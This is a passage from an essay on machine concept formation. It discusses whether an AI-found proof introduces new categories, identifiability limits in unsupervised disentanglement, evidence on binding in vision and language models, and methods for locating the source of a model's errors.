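The code in the Unique Games proof is thus the best candidate for a new category. The model had to define the code, establish its properties and use them in later steps, which Thompson's program did not have to do. A defender of the any-program version can still object that the definition must reduce to Lean's basic terms, which people supplied, because Lean accepted it. On this view, the model rearranged what was already there.

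In formal logic, adding a definition to a system never makes new statements in the old vocabulary provable, because one can always replace the defined word with its definition. But the expanded text can be enormous. In a chain of 30 definitions where each one after the first uses the previous one twice, writing out the last in basic terms takes more than 500 million copies of the first. A good definition therefore makes it practical to find and check proofs that would otherwise be far too long.

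The objection is also too broad. It implies that nobody invented a new category by introducing groups, limits or probabilities, since mathematicians can define all of these using only sets. If a category instead counts as new when mathematicians did not have it before October 2026, then a code that Moshkovitz did not recognise is a good candidate, and the any-program version of the thesis looks false.

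It is less clear how far this applies beyond mathematics. A formal language already contains the raw material for every later definition, and nothing relevant lies outside it. It is a small world in Jaeger's sense, though a very rich one. A proof therefore can't show that a robot would notice what it needs to know about an engine block. But a proof does count against Roli and colleagues' claim about mathematics itself, unless they can say what Wiles's insights contributed that the model's search did not.

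They could point to the choice of question, since people had posed the problems and the prompt told the model to solve them even if they were open. Khot contributed the idea that one simple kind of rule might explain why so many different problems are hard to approximate. The economist Joshua Gans, whom thezvi quotes, notes that nobody has yet shown AI to be better than people at making conjectures. This claim would be narrower than the one in the paper, and researchers can test it by asking models for conjectures and seeing which ones mathematicians take up.

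It is also not yet clear whether the new code is a useful concept or a trick that works once. In *Grant Sanderson*, the interviewer Patel and a maker of mathematics videos discuss how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. Évariste Galois had his central ideas about groups by 1832, but they appeared in print only in 1846. Aaronson expects mathematicians who come to understand the ideas in OpenAI's papers to do all sorts of new things with them. Researchers could check the code's usefulness more quickly by giving its definition to one copy of a model, withholding it from another copy that has never encountered it, and comparing how many other hardness results each can prove.

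## What can a learner find out about the world's parts from data?

No program can confirm that a network watching a kitchen has divided it into the right parts, in the way a proof checker can confirm that a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is valid. Even if we set aside the doubts about islands and amoebas and assume that the kitchen really does consist of parts that vary separately, a learner may still be unable to work out from observation what those parts are.

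Statisticians call this a question of identifiability, or whether the data and stated assumptions are enough to determine the hidden parts that produced the data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates it with a coin. Anyone who flips a real coin often enough can find its probability of heads as precisely as they like. But if a computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" when the number is above zero, the share of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. Heads comes up 84% of the time when μ and σ are both 1, and also when they are both 5, so no number of results can show which values the computer used.

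### Two causes that look the same from every angle

The same thing can happen with the parts of a scene. Let s₁ be how hot a cup is and s₂ how full it is. Suppose that they vary independently and that each follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in suitable units. The learner never sees them, but gets readings from two sensors:

x₁ = s₁ + s₂
x₂ = s₁ − s₂

Now rotate the pair of causes through any angle θ:

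t₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ
t₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

Each new quantity has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Their covariance is −sin θ cos θ + sin θ cos θ = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, this makes them independent. So t₁ and t₂ have the same joint distribution as s₁ and s₂. At 45°, the first sensor reads √2 t₁ and the second reads −√2 t₂. A learner could therefore conclude that each sensor measures its own single cause, when each actually responds to both heat and fullness.

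Both accounts predict independent readings with a variance of 2, so no amount of data can distinguish them. A scatter plot of the two causes is a round cloud, which looks the same when rotated. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, stresses that this exception for Gaussian causes is genuine and not due to a weakness in the proofs. Goodman's emeralds were an easier case because examining one tomorrow would separate green from grue, whereas these two accounts also agree about every future reading.

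Even if the accounts predict the same readings, it matters which is right as soon as somebody acts. Heating the cup changes s₁ but not s₂, whereas it changes both t₁ and t₂. A robot that tried to change t₁ alone would find that no single knob in the kitchen does this.

### Why independence is not enough

The problem goes away in this example if the causes aren't Gaussian. Suppose heat and fullness are each equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. A scatter plot of them fills a square. After a rotation of 45°, the square stands on one corner. When t₁ is as large as possible, t₂ has to be zero, so t₁ and t₂ are not independent.

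Independent component analysis uses this. A sum of independent quantities is usually closer to a Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so the method searches for the combinations of readings that are least Gaussian. If at most one cause is Gaussian, the method can recover all the causes, apart from their order, sign, scale and zero point.

But this only works if the sensors add up the causes in fixed proportions, and cameras don't. For more complicated sensors, Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952. People's heights and weights, for example, are correlated, but we can replace each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height, and a person's height and percentile together still determine their weight. But we could instead keep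 the weight and replace the height with its percentile among people of the same weight. This gives a different pair of independent factors that also explains the data perfectly.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a general theorem of this kind. In a disentangled representation, each number tracks one factor, such as size or brightness. Learning one is unsupervised if nobody tells the learner what the factors are. Let z be two or more independent factors with a joint probability density. Then infinitely many one-to-one functions f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, even though every component of f(z) depends on every component of z.

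The idea of the proof is to make the factors Gaussian, rotate them and change them back:

f(z) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(z))))

Here g turns each factor into its percentile, h turns each percentile into the matching value of a standard Gaussian, and A is a rotation or reflection that mixes all the factors. Suppose an object is at the 50th percentile for size and the 90th for brightness. The matching Gaussian values are 0 and 1.28. A 45° rotation turns them into 0.91 and 0.91, both at the 82nd percentile. If the object's brightness falls to the 50th percentile, both new numbers fall to the 50th too. Someone who used these numbers would describe a change in brightness alone as a change in two things.

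A process that generates images from z could equally well start from f(z), undo f and produce the same images. A learner that sees only the images gets the same data either way, so it gives the same answer, which can't separate the factors correctly in both cases. Unsupervised disentanglement is therefore impossible without assumptions. The learner has to favour some solutions over others, and those solutions have to fit the world. Locatello and colleagues add that disentanglement may still work in practice, since real images may have a structure that a learner can exploit.

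They also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of simple images whose factors they knew, using six methods meant to separate those factors. How well a network separated them depended more on its random starting point and settings than on the method. Without labels for the true factors, they could not tell which networks had separated them well. They also found no evidence that networks that did so needed fewer examples to learn a later task, so separating the factors well doesn't automatically make a network learn better. But the networks were small, and all six methods were variants of a single design.

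### What lifts the limit?

Change over time can help. Suppose that in some weeks the cup's heat varies more, with a variance of 4 instead of 1. The covariance of the two sensor readings equals the variance of s₁ minus the variance of s₂, so it rises from 0 to 3. The account in which each sensor measures its own independent cause no longer fits, while the true account still fits if one variance is changed. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, changes like this can make independent causes identifiable even for complicated sensors, if the changes are large enough and the learner knows which period each observation comes from. The order of events helps too. If heat and fullness are independent, heat now is also independent of fullness an hour ago and a day ago. A false pair of causes may pass this test at one moment, but is much less likely to pass it at every delay.

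*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) doesn't require the periods to be labelled, but it makes other assumptions. A round cloud of points has a symmetry that lets two accounts fit the same data, but two clouds of different shapes in different places usually have no such symmetry. Wu proved that if the causes form such a mixture of Gaussian clouds and produce the observations through piecewise linear rules, the data can determine both the causes and the rules up to a change of coordinates. If the causes are also independent within each cloud, only their order, scale and zero point remain undetermined.

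Interventions give more direct evidence. Heating the cup by one unit raises both readings by 1. Filling it by one unit raises the first reading by 1 and lowers the second by 1. After a few such changes, a learner that assumes people usually alter one thing at a time can identify the two causes. Under the rotated account, each change would have to be a coincidence in which two causes moved by equal amounts. As an example of such data, *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) cites experiments in which biologists alter one gene at a time and measure the activity of many others.

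The learner may not need to know what an intervention changed. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) surveys proofs that cover interventions on unknown targets and pairs of observations from before and after a change. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) also drops the requirement that each intervention affect only one variable. Its proof instead requires the relations among the causes to change enough, while the way the causes produce the observations stays fixed.

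A learner can instead assume sparsity, meaning that each observation depends on only a few causes. Suppose that two sensors respond only to heat, two only to fullness and a fifth to both. The true account needs six links between causes and sensors. Rotating the causes by 45° makes the fifth sensor depend on only one cause but the other four depend on both, so the rotated account needs nine links. Any other rotation needs ten, unless it only swaps the causes or changes their signs. A learner that picks the account with the fewest links will therefore find the true one, even if the causes are Gaussian.

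People can rarely verify these assumptions in practice, so *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what a learner can recover with weaker ones. If the process that generates the data is smooth and reversible, and the learner prefers sparse links, it can still separate the causes that two groups of observations share from those that affect only one group. For example, a learner with a camera and a microphone could separate whatever affects both the picture and the sound from whatever affects only the picture, even if it couldn't separate every cause within each of those sets. If the pattern of links is varied enough, the learner can recover all the causes.

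### Finding the objects in a picture

Objects are harder to recover than single causes, because each object has several properties, such as a cup's position, size and colour, and some objects often appear together, as cups and saucers do. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, gave the first proof that a learner can recover objects without labels. They represent each object by a slot, a group of numbers that describe its properties, and make two main assumptions about how slots produce an image.

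Brady and colleagues make two assumptions about images. The first is that each pixel depends on at most one object. The second is that the parts of an object share information. Suppose it takes three numbers to describe a cup, and each half of its picture depends on all three. Describing both halves still takes only three numbers, whereas describing two separate cups takes six. Brady and colleagues use this difference to define where one object ends and another begins. They proved that if a learner can reconstruct every image perfectly, and each pixel in its reconstruction depends on at most one slot, then each slot matches exactly one object. The slots may be in any order, and each may encode its object in a different way. The objects don't have to be independent, so the result still holds when cups and saucers tend to appear together.

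Brady and colleagues note that there is no agreed definition of an object, so the theorem shows only that a learner can find objects as they define them. That definition excludes common scenes. If a glass stands in front of a newspaper, the same pixel depends on both, and a cup's shadow changes the pixels of the table.

Later results extend the theorem. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) covers training images that show only some of the possible combinations of objects. *LinSlot* (2026) shows that a learner with the right slots can also separate groups of attributes within each object, under further assumptions about the functions involved and the sizes of the groups.

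### What transformers do without being told

Which assumptions ordinary networks bring with them is a separate question. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested this on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They generated sequences from five hidden processes that run side by side. Three have three hidden states each and emit one of three symbols at every step. The other two have a more general, three-dimensional kind of state and emit one of four symbols.

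The network receives each combination of five symbols as a single token, such as number 347. There are 3³ × 4² = 432 such tokens, plus a marker for the start of a sequence. Nothing about token 347 indicates that it stands for five separate symbols, and the network is trained only to predict the next token.

To predict well, the network has to track how likely the hidden states are. A joint representation tracks the probability of every combination of states. Five parts with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, but the representation needs only 242 dimensions because the probabilities must add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others. A factored representation tracks each part separately and needs only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, because two of each part's three probabilities determine the third.

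The factored representation loses nothing if the parts are independent given the tokens so far. If one part is in a certain state with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.3, the probability of both is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the network doesn't have to store that joint probability separately. But if the parts are still dependent given those tokens, multiplying gives the wrong answer, and ten dimensions are too few to store the correction.

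Shai and colleagues first made the five processes fully independent. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to cover 95% of the variation in the network's activity. After training, it took 11. By the same measure, a factored representation would take 10 and a joint one 135. Each process had roughly its own two dimensions, nearly at right angles to those of the others. The main network's activity vectors had 120 entries, too few for the full joint representation, but networks with 480 entries gave similar results.

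Next, they arranged the processes in a chain, so that each one depended on the symbols of those before it. The states of the processes now varied together, but given the tokens, one could still track each process separately without losing information. The networks again learned a factored representation.

In the third setting, factoring reduced accuracy. A random token replaced the real one with a fixed probability. A real token carries information about all five processes and a random one carries none, but the network can't distinguish them with certainty. Its best estimates for the five processes therefore become linked. Yet at every noise level, the networks' activity first shrank to about ten dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. When one token in five was random, it stayed close to that. At higher noise levels, it gradually expanded into more dimensions, and the networks recovered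 the lost accuracy.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in tendency to divide the world into parts. Locatello's theorem requires an assumption of this kind, and nobody had to add this one deliberately. The tendency may arise simply because the parts are each easier to learn than the links between them.

These were small models trained on synthetic data, though. The main networks had four layers and trained on sequences of eight tokens, and the data did consist of five parts, or nearly did. Older recurrent networks showed the pattern less clearly. The experiment doesn't establish that a large model trained on text or video factors its representations in the same way, and some researchers argue that ordinary training leaves representations badly organised. The team could also check each process's dimensions because they had designed the processes, whereas nobody has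 a list of a kitchen's parts to check against.

### When should a category split or merge?

All these results assume a fixed set of true parts, but people's categories change. Greek astronomers once had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, which turned out to be the same planet. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a rule for such changes, based on the length of descriptions. Let K(A) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a record of experience A. Divide A into parts B and C so that any one of the three can be worked out from the other two. The cost of the division is

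excess = K(B) + K(C) − K(A)

A good division has a small excess, meaning that the descriptions of its parts overlap little and add little that was not in the record. Suppose a video of a cat beside a cup takes 10,000 bits to describe. Describing the cat and the cup separately might take 6,000 and 4,100 bits, an excess of 100. If the scene were split down the middle of the cat, describing the two halves might take 7,000 and 6,000 bits, an excess of 3,000, because both descriptions would cover the same fur. Separate accounts of the morning star and the evening star likewise describe the same orbit twice, so merging them saves bits.

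A learner assigns something new, roughly, to the existing concept that allows the shortest description of it. A brown puddle on the table is easier to describe with a description of the coffee already in hand than with only a description of the table, so the concept of the coffee would expand to include the puddle. The learner can move the puddle to another concept if that later gives a shorter description. The clustering method k-means is a crude version of this, in which each data point joins the group with the nearest centre.

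The proposal explains how a learner could revise its categories without a list of permitted ones, but it still needs assumptions. No program can compute K in general, so a real learner has to use whatever compression methods it has. Putting everything into one part and nothing into the other also gives an excess near zero. Hu replies that such a division would not survive competition, because another concept could allow a shorter description of some of the data and take it over. The outcome then depends on the available methods and computing time. The rule also doesn't solve the problem of the two sensors. Heat and fullness share no information, and neither do their rotated versions, so both divisions have about the same excess.

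### A limit that people share

These impossibility results apply to people as well as computers. A person who saw only the two sensor readings could not recover heat and fullness either. The limit comes from the evidence rather than from what a program can represent, so it does not support the idea that programs are stuck with categories that people can escape.

People get around this limit because they do more than watch. A child who pushes a cup sees the whole cup move while the table stays still. Children probably also start with some useful assumptions from evolution. A robot can push cups too, and its designers can supply assumptions. Language models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into objects. Mitchell complained about this, but such text also provides some of the information that raw observation lacks.

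The results are more troubling for the learned version of the thesis. A network can predict its training data perfectly and still mix up the parts that produced them, and testing it on more data of the same kind will not reveal this. The mistake may show only when someone changes one part alone, such as by heating the cup without filling it.

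## Do today's neural networks represent objects and relations?

A network that correctly separates heat from fullness can still fail when there are two cups on the table, because it also has to record which cup is hot. This is called binding, and the red cup on the white table requires it too. The list "red, green, square, circle" fits both a picture of a red square and a green circle and a picture of a green square and a red circle.

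Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define binding as information about objects beyond what the properties supply. Let O be the list of objects in a picture, F the list of properties that occur in it, and Z the activity of a network that processes it. The binding information in the network is

I(O; Z | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | Z, F)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. If the two pictures are equally likely, someone who has only the list of properties faces one yes-or-no question, so H(O | F) is 1 bit. If the network's activity contains nothing but the four properties, the question stays open and the difference is 0. If it also records that the square is red, no uncertainty remains, and the network has the full bit. Researchers have to choose the possible objects and properties beforehand. The measure can therefore show whether a network combines those properties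 correctly, but not whether they are the right ones to represent.

### The argument from fixed connections

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that the networks of the time generalised poorly because they could not bind information flexibly. To tell the two pictures of a square and a circle apart, a network would have to connect "red" with "square" in one and with "circle" in the other. But its architecture and weights largely determine where information flows, and neither changes after training. As one symptom, Greff and colleagues cited networks that had learned the video game Breakout but failed on versions with a shifted paddle or an added wall.

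They thought the problem could be solved. The brain behaves as if it manipulated symbols without having explicit ones, and they expected networks with the right built-in assumptions to do the same.

The argument is weaker for transformers. Their weights are also fixed after training, but an operation called attention computes, for each new input, how much each token draws on the others. The same weights can therefore route information differently for different pictures, much as a computer's fixed circuits can run different programs. This makes binding possible, but a network still has to learn to do it.

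### Searching for a green L

Psychologists test binding in people by having them search crowded displays. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, gave similar tests to four models that take in both pictures and text, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. In the easy version, the target was a green circle among as many as 50 red ones, so detecting anything green was enough. All four models were always right. In the hard version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so only the combination of colour and shape distinguished it. With five objects, the models were right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and their accuracy fell substantially as the number of objects grew.

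People given enough time rarely make mistakes on the hard version, but they take longer with each added object, which suggests that they look at items one by one. When they have to answer quickly, their accuracy also falls as the display fills up. They may report a red square when the picture contains a green square and a red circle. Campbell and colleagues concluded that the models resembled people who don't have time to look at items one by one.

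The models' accuracy depended on how much the objects had in common as well as how many there were. The models counted more accurately when every object had its own colour and shape than when all the objects were alike. Their scene descriptions contained the most mistakes when many objects shared properties. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle may report a yellow X. In a puzzle about pairs of shapes, putting each pair in its own image, instead of all the pairs in one, raised the share of cases in which GPT-4v identified all the properties from 85% to 100%.

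Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, got a similar result by drawing three horizontal lines across each picture and telling the model to scan it in order. On flat displays of 20 to 50 objects, GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.48 to 0.73, where 1 means it never missed a target or reported one that wasn't there. The instruction without the lines was not enough to produce this gain. The network was the same with and without the lines, so it must have been able to bind better than its ordinary answers suggested.

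Some mistakes about a picture are not binding errors. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that a model can assign every colour to the right object and still report an object that isn't there.

The strongest models have since largely overcome the weakness on simple displays. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) had models look for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and o4-mini 54%, and most of their errors came from missing the T. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have already replaced, were each right 98% of the time (49 of 50 displays).

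Wick also counted the tokens (roughly, words) that each model used for reasoning before it answered. When the red T was present, GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for every letter added to the display, but hardly any more when colour alone identified the T. People's search times follow a similar pattern, except that each added letter slows people down most when there is no target, whereas it increased the models' token use more when there was one. Opus 4.8 typically used only about five tokens in total and was just as accurate, so a long written search isn't necessary.

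### Which patches belong together?

Researchers can't tell from correct answers alone how a network arrived at them, so they also examine its internal activity. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector for each. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the vectors of two patches indicate that the patches belong to the same object. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activity as input without changing the network. The probe combined the two vectors by multiplying their entries, as attention does when comparing tokens.

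The probe classified 90.2% of pairs correctly for DINOv2-Large, a network trained on pictures without labels or marked object boundaries. Always answering "different" would have been correct for 72.6% of pairs, because most pairs come from different objects. DINOv2 was trained to produce consistent outputs for altered versions of the same picture, and much of what those versions share is the objects in them. The probe classified only 76.3% correctly for another vision transformer, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Whether this architecture groups patches into objects evidently depends on how it is trained.

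To check whether the signal mattered, Li and colleagues shuffled it among the patches of each picture. This lowered the score from 35.1% to 28.2% for a system that used the network's activity to outline individual objects. But they caution that they haven't shown a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks.

The 90% figure also makes the grouping look better than it is, because two patches of the same object are usually close together and a probe can score well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that a probe recognised two patches of the same object 97.5% of the time for the smallest objects but only 61.6% for the largest, mainly because of the distance between the patches. The probe also confused two objects of the same class more often than two of different classes, by 12 to 13 percentage points. It grouped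 a part, such as a handle, with the whole mug, which is right for most purposes. This suggests that the networks represent objects partly as coherent regions and partly as kinds of thing, and don't reliably track each individual object.

Huang and colleagues measured how well neural networks bind colours to shapes, using pictures of 18 objects in six colours and six shapes. Knowing which colours and shapes were in a picture still left about 33 bits of uncertainty about how they were combined. A probe recovered 42% of those bits from DINOv2's summary vector for the whole picture, and another probe recovered 94% from the vectors of all the patches. So most of the binding information was in the network, but a system that received only the summary vector would lose more than half of it.

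The type of probe also mattered. A probe that could only take a weighted sum of the summary vector's entries recovered less than 1% of the binding information, while one that could multiply entries recovered 38%. A product can represent the combination of red and square, whereas adding the evidence for each doesn't establish that any object is both.

A probe can find information that the network itself never uses. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of binding, or linking of properties to objects, in models that turn pictures and captions into vectors and compare them. One kind shows up directly in the comparison, while the other is accessible only to a probe trained on picture vectors alone or caption vectors alone. Only the first kind would help the model match a picture of a red square and a green circle with the right caption.

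### Swapping the tags

The best evidence that networks use binding information comes from experiments that change it. Suppose a language model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then has to name Bob's city. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model attaches a tag, which they call a binding ID, to each name and country:

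activity at "Alice" = Alice + person tag 1
activity at "France" = France + country tag 1
activity at "Bob" = Bob + person tag 2
activity at "Thailand" = Thailand + country tag 2

Each term is a vector. To answer the question, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's. The tags don't depend on the particular names or countries, so the same tags work for any new pair, much like the variables x and y in a rule.

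Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two country tags by averaging over many texts, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They then added the difference to the activity at the first country and subtracted it at the second, which swapped the tags but left the countries in place. Before the swap, a version of Meta's LLaMA was right 99% of the time about the first person and 100% about the second. Afterwards, it was right 0% and 3% of the time, because it now gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. When they swapped the people's tags as well, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. If the swaps had merely damaged the network, the second would not have undone the effect of the first. Using random vectors instead of the tags had almost no effect.

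Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports, from nine models and ten tasks, that retrieval by order of appearance works well near the beginning and end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where two other mechanisms provide sharper signals.

A single tag per person is not enough to represent relations, because each person can have several. Suppose Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that two language models arrange such facts in a grid. One direction in the network's activity indicates the person and another indicates the relation, so Berlin occupies the cell for the second person and the second relation. Shifting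 the activity along the relation direction made the original answer less likely and the answer from the neighbouring cell more likely. Disturbing the activity along the grid reduced accuracy, but disturbing it in random directions had little effect.

Vision-language models can use an object's position to identify it. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied Qwen2-VL, a small open model, as it completed a description of coloured shapes. The model's middle layers computed the position of the next object to describe, and later layers retrieved the colour and shape at that position. When Assouel and colleagues swapped two objects' position signals and asked for one object's colour, the model gave the other's 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair.

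They also traced some binding errors to this mechanism. With nine objects, the model was right 99% of the time when the objects had distinct colours and shapes, but 89% when they shared them. With 16 objects, the figures were 79% and 59%. The position signals were weaker in the pictures with shared properties. Replacing them with average signals from pictures with distinct properties raised accuracy to 94% and 70%, closing about half the gap. So Qwen2-VL had a way to bind properties to objects, but it was less precise when objects shared properties, which is when the task depends most on binding.

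### What makes a network learn to bind?

Transformers seem well suited to tags because attention can search for a match. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested whether transformers are necessary. They trained small networks on sequences with the same structure as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", to which the correct answer is "tall". The sequences used arbitrary tokens with new pairings each time, so a network could not memorise the pairings.

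A transformer learned to use tags, and swapping them changed its answer as predicted in every case. The same was true of a multilayer perceptron, a plain network without attention that receives the whole sequence at once. This contradicts the argument from fixed connections, since the perceptron's connections are fixed in the way that Greff and colleagues thought would prevent flexible binding. But the perceptron's sequences were only five tokens long, and nobody yet knows how it implements the tags.

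The training data made more difference than the architecture. In the most varied data, any token could stand for a person or a trait. Li and Webb then restricted more and more tokens to one role each. When every token had a fixed role, the effect of the swap fell from 100% to 44%. The effect was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens, but at or near 100% with all the larger vocabularies they tried.

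In another task, networks had to continue a pattern, for example by completing "sun, hat" with "sun" after seeing "dog, cup, dog". Li and Webb measured whether changing the internal signal for the pattern changed the answer. It did so 98% of the time in networks trained on tokens that could fill either role in the pattern, but almost never in networks trained with each token in a fixed role. The fixed-role networks still did very well on ordinary test questions, but those trained with a small vocabulary failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles, because they had learned which tokens go where instead of the pattern.

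More training sometimes helped as well. Some networks with small vocabularies first learned a statistical shortcut and developed the more general mechanism only long after reaching high accuracy. It isn't clear how far this applies to large language models, which learn from far messier data. Still, two networks can give the same answers on familiar cases when only one of them has learned to bind.

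### A limit of principle, capacity or training?

The swapping experiments show that neural networks can bind. The networks contain states that track which things go together, and changing those states predictably changes the answers. The failures look more like a limit on how many things a network can keep apart at once than an inability to bind in principle.

Campbell and colleagues argue that this limit comes from a useful way of representing things. If a network had a separate code for every combination of properties, nothing learned about red triangles would carry over to red squares. With a factored representation, in which objects share codes for their properties, learning does carry over, but objects with properties in common interfere with each other. Binding errors are therefore a sign that the models represent colours and shapes separately. If they are right, training a model to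 answer in a single step might remove the errors only by making it generalise less well, while looking at objects one at a time would avoid the errors without harming generalisation.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction by training one copy of Qwen2.5-VL to answer directly and another to list each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. In a search task, the training pictures contained at most one target among 50 objects, and the test targets were combinations of colour and shape that had not been targets in training, such as a grey L. Both copies were almost perfect when there was one target. When there were several, which should make the task easier, only the copy that listed objects still did well. In a counting task, both learned to count up to ten objects, but the copy that answered directly fell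 to 0% on larger numbers, while the other generalised well.

This is strong evidence that training can get around the limit for simple shapes. In photographs, both copies had trouble even with the numbers of objects they had trained on, though pointing still generalised better. The method also relied on examples with the coordinates already filled in, which would be hard to produce for every task. Opus 4.8 found Wick's red T with almost no written reasoning, so models may be becoming able to handle more without listing objects. But that display had only 32 letters of three kinds, which makes it much simpler than a cluttered kitchen.

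Binding is therefore a poor candidate for a permanent barrier under the learned version of the thesis. But binding only connects the categories that a network has. The grid that Dai and colleagues found can record that Jose lives in Berlin, but its cells don't contain what follows from living somewhere. Similarly, a network could assign every drink on a table to the right cup and still wrongly predict what happens when a cup tips over.

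## When a machine errs, is its picture of the world to blame?

Suppose a network is given a photograph of a cup tipping over and predicts that the coffee will stay inside. The network may represent cups and liquids badly, as the learned version of the thesis holds, but the error may also have other causes. The photograph may not show whether the cup has a lid, in which case nobody could do better than guess. The network may represent the tilt correctly but fail to infer what follows from it. Or its training may have rewarded lucky guesses and given nothing for "I don't know", so that it answers confidently regardless of what it has inferred.

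### What it takes to blame a representation

To blame the representation, a researcher has to find the internal state that supposedly causes the error, change it and see the error change as predicted. The researcher also has to rule out other explanations, each of which has its own test:

| Suspected cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Input format | Present the same content in another form |
| Missing information | Check whether anyone could answer from the same input |
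| Weak search | Allow more steps, or supply a correct intermediate step |
| Rewards for guessing | Penalise wrong answers and accept "I don't know" |
| Representation | Replace the internal state and predict the new answer |

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, makes this more precise by dividing a language model's work into stages. Software cuts the text into tokens, the network computes a score for every possible next token, a rule selects one, and the software adds it to the text before the next round. The system's sensitivity to a change at stage j is

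Δⱼ = error rate without the change − error rate with the change

If a model gets 40% of questions wrong, but only 25% after a researcher replaces one of its internal states, Δ is 0.15. This doesn't prove that the state was the only cause, because a change at one stage affects all the later ones, and a change somewhere else might have removed the same errors.

When a model miscounts the letters in a word, its input still contains enough information to count them, though in an awkward form. People often blame tokens for the error, because a model may receive "strawberry" as "straw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. Boman points out that the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens. "Straw" has one r and "berry" has two, so a model that had learned these two facts could add them. A researcher could test whether the form matters by splitting the same word into different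 tokens, or test the model's use of written reasoning by inserting the correct spelling into that reasoning.

Even an error that comes from an internal state may not be caused by the ontology. A network with a good category of lids can wrongly represent one cup as having a lid, and people often make this kind of mistake. The thesis needs evidence that the category itself is missing or badly formed.

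### A good map and a lost driver

Keyon Vafa and four co-authors trained transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports that the models were good at planning routes. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' outputs bore little resemblance to Manhattan, and route planning broke down when they introduced detours. They concluded that the transformers' world models were incoherent.

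Researchers have since looked inside one of these models, trained on random walks through the streets. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that the model contained a highly accurate map of Manhattan, and that interventions on its internal activity showed it used the map to navigate. A map reconstructed from a model's outputs does not show whether the model has a bad map or has a good one but loses track of which corner it is on.

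The model's losing its place is no reason to think that it lacks the category of a street or has the wrong streets, though this could also be called a representational error, since the model has to represent its own position. The result covers only the model trained on random walks, so the other models may still have had bad maps.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a similar question about planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which predicts very well where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between the planet and the sun:

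F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also applies to many problems besides predicting orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law.

Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so every position became a pair of tokens. The model predicted the next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

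To find out what else it had learned, they developed a test called an inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is the kind of rule it favours when several fit its examples, as "green" and "grue" both fit the emeralds. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should favour rules that depend on masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe has five steps:

1. Choose a world model to test for, and use it to assign a state to every input.
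2. Make up a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the state.
3. Train a copy of the network on this dataset.
4. Record the copy's answers to new inputs.
5. Repeat this with many made-up datasets and compare the answers.

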